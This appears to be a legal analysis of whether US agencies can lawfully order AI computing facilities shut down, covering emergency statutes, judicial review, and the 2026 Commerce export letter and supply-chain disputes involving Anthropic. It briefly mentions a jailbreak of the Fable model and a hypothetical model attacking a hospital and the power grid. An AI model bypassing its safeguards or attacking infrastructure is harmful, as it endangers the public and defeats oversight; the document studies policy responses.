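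The three security statutes fit somewhat better, because a model's abilities can affect national security or defense. But a dangerous model is never enough by itself to trigger them. IEEPA also requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest, the DPA requires a defense need that the facility can help meet, and the Communications Act requires a war or the threat of one. An operator could sometimes remove the government's authority without changing the model, for instance by buying out a foreign investor.

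An agency cannot fill this gap by citing all five statutes at once. Minor foreign ownership, a polluting generator and a tight electricity market do not combine to create a power that none of the statutes grants. The operator would argue that Congress has expressly let officials stop dangers from mines, aircraft and pollution, but not from AI models. Congress's silence on AI deserves less weight than operators would give it, because most of these statutes were written many decades ago, when Congress was not deciding whether to regulate AI.

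### The risk of pretext

Officials who are worried about an AI model but can regulate only the facility's generators might cite the generators as a reason to close the facility. A court can set the closure order aside if it concludes that the stated reason is a pretext, even though the statute covers that reason.

The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court held that Ross had the power to ask the question and enough evidence to justify the choice, but it sent the decision back, by 5–4, because his explanation seemed "contrived".

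Under the Court's ruling, an agency may have unstated reasons as well as its stated one, and judges ordinarily do not question officials about what they were thinking. If a facility's turbines are poisoning people, the EPA may shut them down even if the administrator is also glad to see the model stop. A court might set the order aside, however, if the pollution alone would not have led the EPA to issue it.

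A judge could often tell from the agency's behavior whether pollution was its real reason for acting. The evidence might show that the EPA had known about the turbines for a year but did not act until two days after the hospital break-in, or that it had left a dirtier plant nearby alone. The terms of the order may be the best evidence. An order that is really about pollution should end when the pollution does. If the EPA kept the facility closed after the operator had connected it to the grid, or offered to lift the order in return for changes to the model, few judges would believe the stated reason.

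Public statements can do similar damage. After threatening Anthropic with the DPA, the administration apparently dropped that plan and declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the designation exceeded the statute and that Hegseth's public statements might have doomed it. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because the government was calling Anthropic's technology a supply-chain risk while preparing to argue that the military could not do without it.

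Challengers have a harder time when the President himself acts on grounds of national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's earlier calls to exclude Muslims, because the stated security reasons were plausible. But courts are unusually deferential about the entry of foreigners, and it is not clear that they would defer as much if a President closed an American business. IEEPA also lets the President use its powers only to deal with the declared threat, so a President who declared an emergency over foreign hackers would violate the statute by using it to stop a purely domestic accident.

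### Could the President act without a statute?

If no statute fits, government lawyers may claim that the Constitution gives the President the power to stop a dangerous facility. Neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine would then apply directly, because the President would not be relying on power from Congress. The claim would still have to be consistent with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

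In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from closing them. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger American troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3. Justice Black wrote that the order had to rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and he found support in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

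Courts now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's concurrence. He thought the President's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action and weakest when he acted against its will. If Congress had neither authorized nor opposed the action, the result might depend more on events and practical needs than on abstract theory.

The President would say that Congress has been silent about halting AI facilities, so his own duty to protect the country should count for more. The operator would reply that Congress has repeatedly addressed emergency control of private business. When Truman seized the steel mills, the DPA included a power to requisition property, which his lawyers considered too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953. It later required a foreign interest for action under IEEPA, and that requirement would mean little if the President could close purely American facilities anyway.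 The Court took a similar view in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. The President's orders extended this to ships coming from those ports, and the Court held a captain liable for following the orders.

The President might also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the government suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it. But Presidents had settled such claims for nearly two centuries with Congress's acceptance, and they have no comparable history of shutting down computers.

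A President's claim to inherent power is strongest during an attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Court accepted that a President may meet force with force without waiting for Congress. If a model at the facility were disabling the power grid and the operator could not or would not stop it, few judges would condemn a President for cutting off the building immediately. They would be less willing to accept such action once the attack was over and Congress had had time to act. A 60-day halt based on inherent power would therefore be hard to defend beyond its first days, and Order B would almost certainly fail because it covers facilities that have played no part in an attack.

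### How the statutes compare

The ranking below assumes that the government wants to stop a facility because its model is dangerous. Other aims would change the ranking. For example, section 303 of the Clean Air Act would come first if the problem were smoke from the turbines.

| Rank | Statute | What must be true | Support for Order A | Support for Order B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IEEPA | The President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreigner has an interest in the property | Good if the foreign threat and interest are substantial; otherwise poor | Poor, because many facilities above the threshold may have no relevant foreign tie |
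| 2 | Defense Production Act, Title I | The national defense needs the facility's capacity, and Congress has kept the act in force | Fair if the machines go to defense work; poor if they stand idle | Poor in peacetime; better in a major war with a shortage of chips |
| 3 | Communications Act, section 706 | The President has proclaimed a war or threat of war | Fair for serving in an actual war; poor for training | Poor, because computing power does not make a building a wire facility |
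| 4 | Clean Air Act, section 303 | Pollution from the site presents an imminent and substantial danger | Good against dirty generators; none against the model | None |
| 5 | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | There is a war or an electricity emergency | A brief power cut at most | None |

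## What did the June 2026 order against two AI models show?

A Commerce Department letter about exports is probably the closest the federal government has come to a halt order on AI. On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving foreigners access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the requirement 18 days later.

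### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards and Mythos to a more limited group with some safeguards removed.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

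The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. For four days the public had little more than Anthropic's description of it and an official's confirmation, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the department had sent it. Bloomberg then obtained and published the text, which largely matched Anthropic's description. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license, "until further notice", before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The department's rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the letter was slightly narrower than Anthropic's statement suggested.

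The reasons for the letter are harder to establish. Anthropic, which has a strong commercial interest in the matter, said that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had described it only orally. As the company understood it, someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

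The government described a more serious problem. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, it said that a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable the abilities of Mythos, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before a House committee, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Without seeing that evaluation, an outsider cannot tell whether the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic claimed.

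Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases from the leading developers. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so.

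On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The government thus obtained promises about future models that it might have struggled to demand under any statute.

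### How an export statute reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department controls exports under ECRA, the 2018 statute on civilian technology with military uses. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a license for export to some or all destinations. Neither model seems to have been on the list. A rule issued in January 2025 would have added the weights of advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

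The department can also require a license without changing the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a specified export now needs a license. ECRA expressly allows these individual notices. The department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It can act quickly against a single company because, as Kessler told the committee, the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications.

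Such an order still needs a legal ground, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two that Lutnick gave. One was a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would want a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them. But Lutnick's letter covered the whole world, so Anthropic needed a license even to serve an accountant in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation so broadly.

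The other ground was a section of ECRA that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it isn't tied to particular countries. But Congress attached an interagency and public notice process to this power, and two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said there had been no interagency review, because an is-informed letter does not require one. That may justify skipping review under the military intelligence regulation, but it does not show that the department could skip a process Congress required for emerging technologies.

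Neither ground explains how an export statute could apply to people in California. The department relied on the deemed-export rule for that. The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to the foreigner's home country. An American firm that shows a Canadian engineer its controlled designs in San Francisco has, for legal purposes, exported them to Canada. The rule is secure because Congress included such releases in ECRA's definition of an export, but it is much less clear what counts as a release.

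### Is using a hosted model an export?

A developer that gives a foreigner a copy of a model's weights has almost certainly exported something, because whoever has the weights and the model's design can run it anywhere. The letter was therefore easiest to defend where it applied to foreign employees who worked with the weights directly. Ordinary users never receive the weights, only answers to the questions they send to a model running in a data center.

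The government can reply that a model's answers may themselves be dangerous. If a model gives a hacker in Moscow a working program for breaking into a power station, he does not need the model's weights. ECRA defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Rozenshtein has suggested that some of a model's answers might meet this definition. If so, the developer exports technology whenever it sends such an answer abroad. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology. She finds the government's case persuasive and thinks it cautious to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

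Foreign developers may also be able to copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. On this argument, giving foreign developers access to a model is a slow way of transferring it to them.

The opposing case begins with the Commerce Department's earlier guidance to companies. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, the department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the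 version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, a conversation should not count as one just because distillation is possible.

Rozenshtein's theory avoids some of these difficulties, but it doesn't fit Lutnick's letter. He required a license for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Most of their answers wouldn't help anyone make one.

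Anthropic also has a weaker argument. Commerce exempts software that a company has made widely available to the public, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Fable might plausibly qualify. But Anthropic had let the public use Fable while keeping the software to itself. Claiming that it had published the model would also be hard to reconcile with its claim that no user had received it.

The better view is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export. The department could still control the model's weights, and perhaps answers that contain working attack code. ECRA also gives it some power over what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, even when they export nothing. It could use that power to stop a developer from serving the Russian military, but not to cut off a law office in Canada.

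### What Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine would add

ECRA exempts the department from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so a challenger would need another route into court. A judge who reached the merits would have to decide what "export" and "technology" mean without deferring to Lutnick. She could give his reading some weight under *Skidmore*, but it was new and contradicted the department's earlier opinions. Those opinions would help the challenger more, because the department had held that view for nine years when Congress passed ECRA.

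The government might point out that "release" also appears in the department's own regulations. Courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which *Loper Bright* did not overrule. But the regulation must be genuinely ambiguous, and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment and not unfairly surprise people. The surprise alone would probably be enough for a court to refuse to defer to a private letter that departs from three public opinions.

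The major questions doctrine would give Anthropic or its customers another argument. The letter concerned one company and was in effect for less than three weeks, so it looks more like Order A than Order B. But if answering a foreigner's question exports the system that produced the answer, the department could require a license for almost any online software with foreign users. It could also choose, by private letter, which AI developers may serve foreign users. A court that considers everything an interpretation of the law would allow, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia*, would have good reason to call that power major.

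Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked this power. The bill is slightly stronger evidence than most pending bills because the department had publicly taken the same view.

The government would have better answers here than the Secretary has for Order B. ECRA is recent and refers to emerging technologies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security regularly judges the military value of technology. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Learning Resources*, also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. These points might persuade a court that the question is not major, but the department would still have to show that use counts as an export. As in the student loan case, a judge could rule against the government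 on the statute's ordinary meaning and mention the doctrine only afterward.

### Why the order set no precedent

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23, claiming that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

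No judge has approved or rejected the department's reading. Anthropic's compliance doesn't show that the reading was right, because a company may obey a doubtful order when the penalties for defying a valid one are severe. Lutnick did not concede anything either. The government could cite the letter as past practice in a future case, but one novel order, withdrawn after 18 days, would carry little weight compared with the long practice courts have relied on.

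The letter may have had more influence outside the courts, because an agency can get a good deal of cooperation from companies when none of them wants to be the first to test its power. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. By then, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI had done so while objecting to the practice as a long-term arrangement.

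### Why an order about access is not a halt order

Lutnick did not forbid any training or order any computers shut down, and Anthropic could use the same chips to run its other models. A similar letter would have far less effect on a developer that already checked its customers' nationality.

If the Secretary in the running example had the Commerce Department's powers, Order A would have to be directed at foreigners, for example by requiring a license before foreign engineers handled a model's weights. Losing those engineers might badly delay a training run, but an operator with enough American staff could continue it. Order B would be no easier to defend, because a facility does not export anything merely by being large.

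The distinction would matter less to a judge assessing the order's economic significance. If officials know that a company can comply only by switching a model off, the judge can fairly count the whole shutdown among the order's effects. But Congress gave the department power over exports, and the department does not gain power over domestic computing just because a particular company cannot separate the two.

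### The supply-chain cases

Anthropic's other dispute with the government did produce rulings. In March 2026, after the quarrel over military use of its models, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation lets the Defense Department keep a supplier's products out of its systems, but does not stop anyone else from buying them.

One of the statutes, section 3252 of title 10, defines the risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The judge ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read the definition as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, and found that a company arguing openly about its contract was doing nothing similar. The government asked for deference on predictions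 of risk, but she answered that even maximum deference would not help, because the department had no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She also held that the designation violated the First Amendment and due process.

The statute required Hegseth to find in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He had signed statements saying so, but the judge found no evidence in the record that anyone had considered such measures. He had also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this.

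The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that statute 2–1. Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in the plain sense of the word when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's motives did not matter. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

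The two courts reached opposite results on the statutory question in the same dispute, largely because Congress had used different words. Although officials had invoked national security, the California judge still required them to satisfy the word "adversary". The D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover a developer that trains its model to refuse orders, which Congress probably did not have in mind in 2018. "Export" in ECRA works more like "adversary", because the government has to meet that condition before its concern about a model has any legal weight.

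The D.C. Circuit's decision only modestly helps a Secretary who wants to stop a facility. Hegseth was deciding what the military would buy and what its contractors could use on military work, and the government has always had wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A court is likely to want clearer authorization from Congress before it lets an agency decide whether a company may run its computers at all.

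## Could a court act before the halt had done its work?

A halt order binds the operator until a court suspends it. Judges apply Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine when they interpret a statute, so neither protects an operator until somebody sues, and by then the machines are probably off. Even an operator with an excellent case may lose weeks of computing before a judge rules.

### Who can sue, and where

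The operator in Order A can sue. The APA lets any person "aggrieved" by agency action ask a court to review it, and having to switch off a $50 billion facility is an obvious injury.

Customers can sue too if they show that the order caused their loss and that a court could remedy it. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government could have answered that the letter restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. But courts generally hold the government responsible when a third party reacts predictably to its order. Customers would more easily show that Order A caused their loss, because it stops the machines that serve them.

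Some statutes limit who can sue. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the dispute over the nuclear waste license, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) considered a statute that lets only a "party" challenge the Commission's licensing orders. Texas had sent the Commission comments but never formally joined the proceeding, so it could not sue. If the invented statute used the same word, a customer might be unable to sue, because an emergency order may involve no proceeding for the customer to join.

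The statute also determines which court hears the case. A case usually starts in a federal district court, either in Washington or where the facility is. An operator in Texas would probably sue in Texas, because appeals from there go to the Fifth Circuit, which has found that a single license raised a major question. Congress sends some disputes straight to a court of appeals. Because this applied to one of Anthropic's two supply-chain designations, the company had to challenge them in two courts at once, and within two weeks the courts disagreed about whether to suspend them.

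### The test for suspending an order

The operator would ask for a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the order during the lawsuit, or a stay, which suspends the order itself. To get an injunction, the operator must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Judges treat the last two as one question when the government is the defendant. The test for a stay is similar. In an emergency, a judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. The restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days.

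The two doctrines bear on the first requirement. An operator challenging Order B could make a strong showing, while one challenging Order A would have a closer case.

Lost money is usually not irreparable harm, because the losing side can repay it. But the federal government is largely immune from claims for damages. In its April 8, 2026 order on Anthropic's request for a stay, the D.C. Circuit accepted that losses the company could never recover were irreparable. The operator in Order A should therefore meet this requirement easily.

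### Danger against lost revenue

The D.C. Circuit refused the stay anyway. It called the statutory questions novel and difficult, declined to discuss who was likely to win, and decided on the balance of hardships alone. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against forcing the military, during an armed conflict, to keep using a supplier it no longer trusted. A court that reasons this way can put off considering either doctrine for months.

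The Supreme Court took the opposite approach in the OSHA case. The government predicted that the vaccine rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, and employers predicted billions of dollars in costs. The majority said it was not the Court's role to weigh those lives against those costs. It had already concluded that OSHA probably lacked the power to issue the rule, and that was enough to block it.

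The operator in Order A has a better claim than Anthropic had in the D.C. Circuit, because it only wants to run its own machines and is not asking the government to use them. But the Secretary can point out that a model at the facility has already attacked a hospital. A judge who is unsure about the law may well leave a 60-day order in place and hear the case quickly, since a second attack could do harm that no later ruling would undo. Or she might compromise by letting the facility restart without the suspect model. Order B is harder to defend on these grounds, because many of the operators it stops have caused no harm and the order has no end date.

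### What relief remains after *Trump v. CASA*

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. District judges had been blocking the President's order on birthright citizenship nationwide, even for people who had not sued.

This makes little difference to Order A. If the operator wins, the facility restarts and its customers benefit without having sued. If only a customer sues, a judge would have to decide how much of the facility must run to serve that customer, which could be a small fraction of it.

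Under Order B, an injunction for one operator would leave the others shut. They could bring their own suits or a class action, or ask a court to set aside the whole order under section 706 of the APA (vacatur). The justices expressly did not rule on vacatur in *CASA*. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2025), in *Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials*, observe that it has the same effect as a universal injunction and that Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh have strongly suggested that courts have the power to grant it. The matter is still unsettled, and the Biden administration had also questioned whether courts could vacate a rule for everyone, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

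Sohoni (2026) finds that many lower courts still grant broad relief, which makes the effect of *CASA* hard to estimate. *CASA* would probably matter most if the President issued the halt himself under a statute such as IEEPA. The APA does not cover the President's own actions, so the operators might have to rely on injunctions against the officials who carry out his order.

### Two timelines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began its eviction ban on September 4, 2020, and repeatedly extended it. In the case that reached the Supreme Court, a district judge ruled against the ban on May 5, 2021, but suspended her own ruling during the appeal. On June 29, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave the ban in force. Justice Kavanaugh thought the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he cast the deciding vote to leave the ban in force because it was due to expire in about a month.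 The CDC let it lapse on July 31 and issued a narrower one on August 3. The Court ended that one on August 26, 356 days after the first ban began.

The OSHA case moved much faster. OSHA published its vaccine rule on November 5, 2021, and the Fifth Circuit suspended it the next day. On December 17, the Sixth Circuit, which had taken over the litigation, lifted the suspension. The Supreme Court blocked the rule on January 13, 2022, 69 days after publication. Employers never had to begin the weekly tests, because the rule had given them time to prepare. Courts would not have that time to act before an order that took effect immediately.

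The difference came largely from what the judges did while the cases were pending. A court suspended the OSHA rule on its second day, but the eviction ban stayed in force for most of a year, even after a judge had ruled in the landlords' favor.

### A timeline for Order A

Anthropic's cases suggest how long a dispute over Order A might take. The President and Hegseth announced their measures against the company on February 27, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that a California judge issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 but delayed it for seven days so that the government could appeal. The injunction took effect on April 2, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The judge issued a final ruling in late August. The D.C. Circuit expedited its case, which still took until September 25.

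The table applies those intervals, and the 69 days of the OSHA case, to Order A. It assumes that the operator sues on the third day and that idle equipment loses about $27 million in value a day, as in the earlier estimate.

| Day | Event | Value lost if the facility is still shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary issues Order A and the operator stops the machines | None yet |
| 3 | The operator sues and asks for a temporary restraining order | $80 million |
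| 5 | The judge rules on that request | $135 million |
| 27 | The judge rules on a preliminary injunction | $730 million |
| 34 | An injunction takes effect after a week's delay for an appeal | $920 million |
| 60 | Order A expires | $1.6 billion |
| 69 | The Supreme Court rules, at the speed of the OSHA case | The order is over |
| 181 | The district judge gives a final ruling | The order is over |

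An operator who wins a restraining order on day 5 avoids most of the loss, but one who must wait for the injunction loses more than half of the 60 days. The Supreme Court would rule nine days after the halt had expired. An early victory may not last, because the government can ask a higher court to suspend it. By the summer of 2025, the second Trump administration had succeeded in 20 of the 25 emergency cases the Supreme Court had decided, according to Hickman and colleagues. The government chooses which losses to take to the Court, so an ordinary dispute over a facility might not go the same way.

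The case might continue after day 60. Courts normally dismiss a dispute that no longer has practical consequences, but they make an exception if the challenged action is too short to litigate and the same company is likely to face it again. Sixty days is short enough, and the operator would still have to show that the Secretary might well issue another halt against it. A ruling in its favor would protect it from the next order but would not restore the lost computing time.

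### When the APA does not apply

The Commerce Department faces much weaker review than the Secretary would. With narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts the department's functions under ECRA from most of the APA, including the rules on public comment and section 706, the provision on which Roberts based *Loper Bright*.

A company can still ask for ultra vires review by arguing that officials plainly exceeded their statutory power. A Chinese textile company tried this after the department restricted exports to it over forced labor in Xinjiang. It argued that the provision directing the department to list foreign companies covered dangers such as terrorism and weapons programs, but not human rights. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) answered that another clause allowed any other action "necessary" to carry out the statute. The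 company had to identify a clear and mandatory prohibition, and Congress's silence on human rights did not amount to one. He acknowledged that this test was harder for challengers than *Chevron*.

*NRC v. Texas* confirmed in 2025, a year after *Loper Bright*, that ultra vires review is very narrow. The agency must have violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and the challenger must have had no other adequate way to get review. The Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and thought Texas had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim.

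ECRA's exemption therefore changes the legal question from whether the government can show clear permission, under the major questions doctrine, to whether the challenger can show a clear prohibition, under ultra vires review. Vague language such as "necessary" hurts the government under the first test but helps it under the second. A judge might think that serving a hosted model is not an export and still uphold an order that treats it as one, because no provision forbids that reading. A challenger would have a better chance if the department had skipped a procedure that Congress made mandatory. The challenger could also raise constitutional claims, which courts are reluctant to let Congress bar.

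The invented statute has no such exemption, so the operator in Order A can rely on ordinary APA review and doesn't need an ultra vires claim. This can matter a great deal, as *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) shows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the supply-chain statute and under the APA, but rejected its separate ultra vires claim.

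### Secret evidence and security findings

Secret evidence mainly affects the dispute over facts. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the government may show classified information to a reviewing court without the company present. If the Secretary did the same, the operator might never learn how officials traced the attack on the hospital to its facility, and would have trouble rebutting their account. But the statute is public, so the operator could still argue that "measures" does not include shutdowns.

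The government also has limited power to withhold its evidence, even when a case concerns national security. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and answer it.

Judges also defer to security findings mostly on matters of fact and prediction. In September, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not work as expected in a defense system, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Deference was not enough for the government to win in California, where its only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The Secretary should therefore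 assemble the evidence for Order A before issuing it.

*Changji* went further and gave the government extra deference on the meaning of security and foreign affairs statutes. Katsas wrote the opinion in 2022, when *Chevron* was still in force. That deference would be hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright* in an APA case, but it may survive where ECRA excludes section 706.

### Why a company might obey and not sue

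*Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), published by the market research firm Forecast International three days after the June letter, gave two reasons to doubt that the restrictions would last. Both assumed that Anthropic would challenge them in court. Instead, the company complied and settled the matter with the Commerce Department in 18 days, while its injunction in California had taken 27 days to win.

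Defying the order while testing its legality would have been dangerous. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion's complaint claimed that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. A company can obey first and sue the next morning, but it may prefer to negotiate because it may need the same officials to approve its exports or buy its models. A lawsuit might also reveal embarrassing facts about its security, and winning would do little to protect its reputation if the model then caused a disaster.

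Customers have less to fear from the government, but they know little about the evidence and may not be able to afford a long case. An operator that does sue also helps its competitors, who gain a precedent without paying for the lawsuit or angering the government.

Officials can take advantage of these delays. When the Biden administration issued its second eviction ban in August 2021, Biden admitted that most of the constitutional scholars consulted thought it unlikely to survive, but he said the litigation would probably give the government time to distribute rental aid. The government gained 23 days. A Secretary who needs only a few weeks to inspect a facility or extract promises from its operator could make the same calculation about Order A. Order B offers less opportunity, because many companies would have reason to sue and the order would still be in force when the courts ruled.

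## What statutory wording would survive review?

Congress could remove most of the doubt about Orders A and B by replacing "such measures as are necessary" in the statute. Neither Loper Bright nor the major questions doctrine prevents Congress from authorizing halt orders, because both depend on what the statute says. Congress has already written explicit powers to stop other kinds of dangerous work, and it has put tight limits on some of its largest delegations.

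### How Congress hands over large powers

In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts compared IEEPA with the statutes that let Presidents impose tariffs. Those statutes name the power, usually with the word "duty", and limit it. Two cap the duty at 50 percent, and one of these also requires it to fall after a year. Several require an investigation first. Under one, the International Trade Commission must investigate, hold public hearings and report its findings. Under another, the Trade Representative must consult the foreign country and publish the results. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gives the President unusually wide discretion, but only after the Commerce Secretary finds that imports threaten to impair national security.

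Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the passage that describes these limits. But six justices joined the part in which the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress would have expressly named such an extraordinary power, and that Congress grants tariff power "clearly and with careful constraints".

Naming the power is therefore the most important part of drafting a halt statute. Limits such as a cap or an end date make it easier to believe that Congress understood how much power it was delegating, though the Court did not hold that every clearly named power must have them. The comparison with tariffs is imperfect because the Constitution gives taxation specifically to Congress, which Roberts thought called for extra caution, so a judge might accept a looser grant of power over computing facilities.

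The case also gives Congress a reason to list mild powers as well as drastic ones. IEEPA lets the President prohibit imports, and the government argued that the power to "regulate" them must therefore include tariffs, which are less drastic than a ban. The Court answered that a tax differs in kind from a ban. By the same reasoning, a statute that only lets the Secretary close a facility might not let the Secretary require new monitoring equipment before it reopens.

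### Stop powers that already exist

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend a license immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. The order must describe the violation or hazardous condition and specify the proposed action. The license holder normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. It can also argue immediately that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC (2015) clarified that the license holder must produce some evidence against the order, and the staff must then persuade the presiding officer that the evidence for it is adequate.

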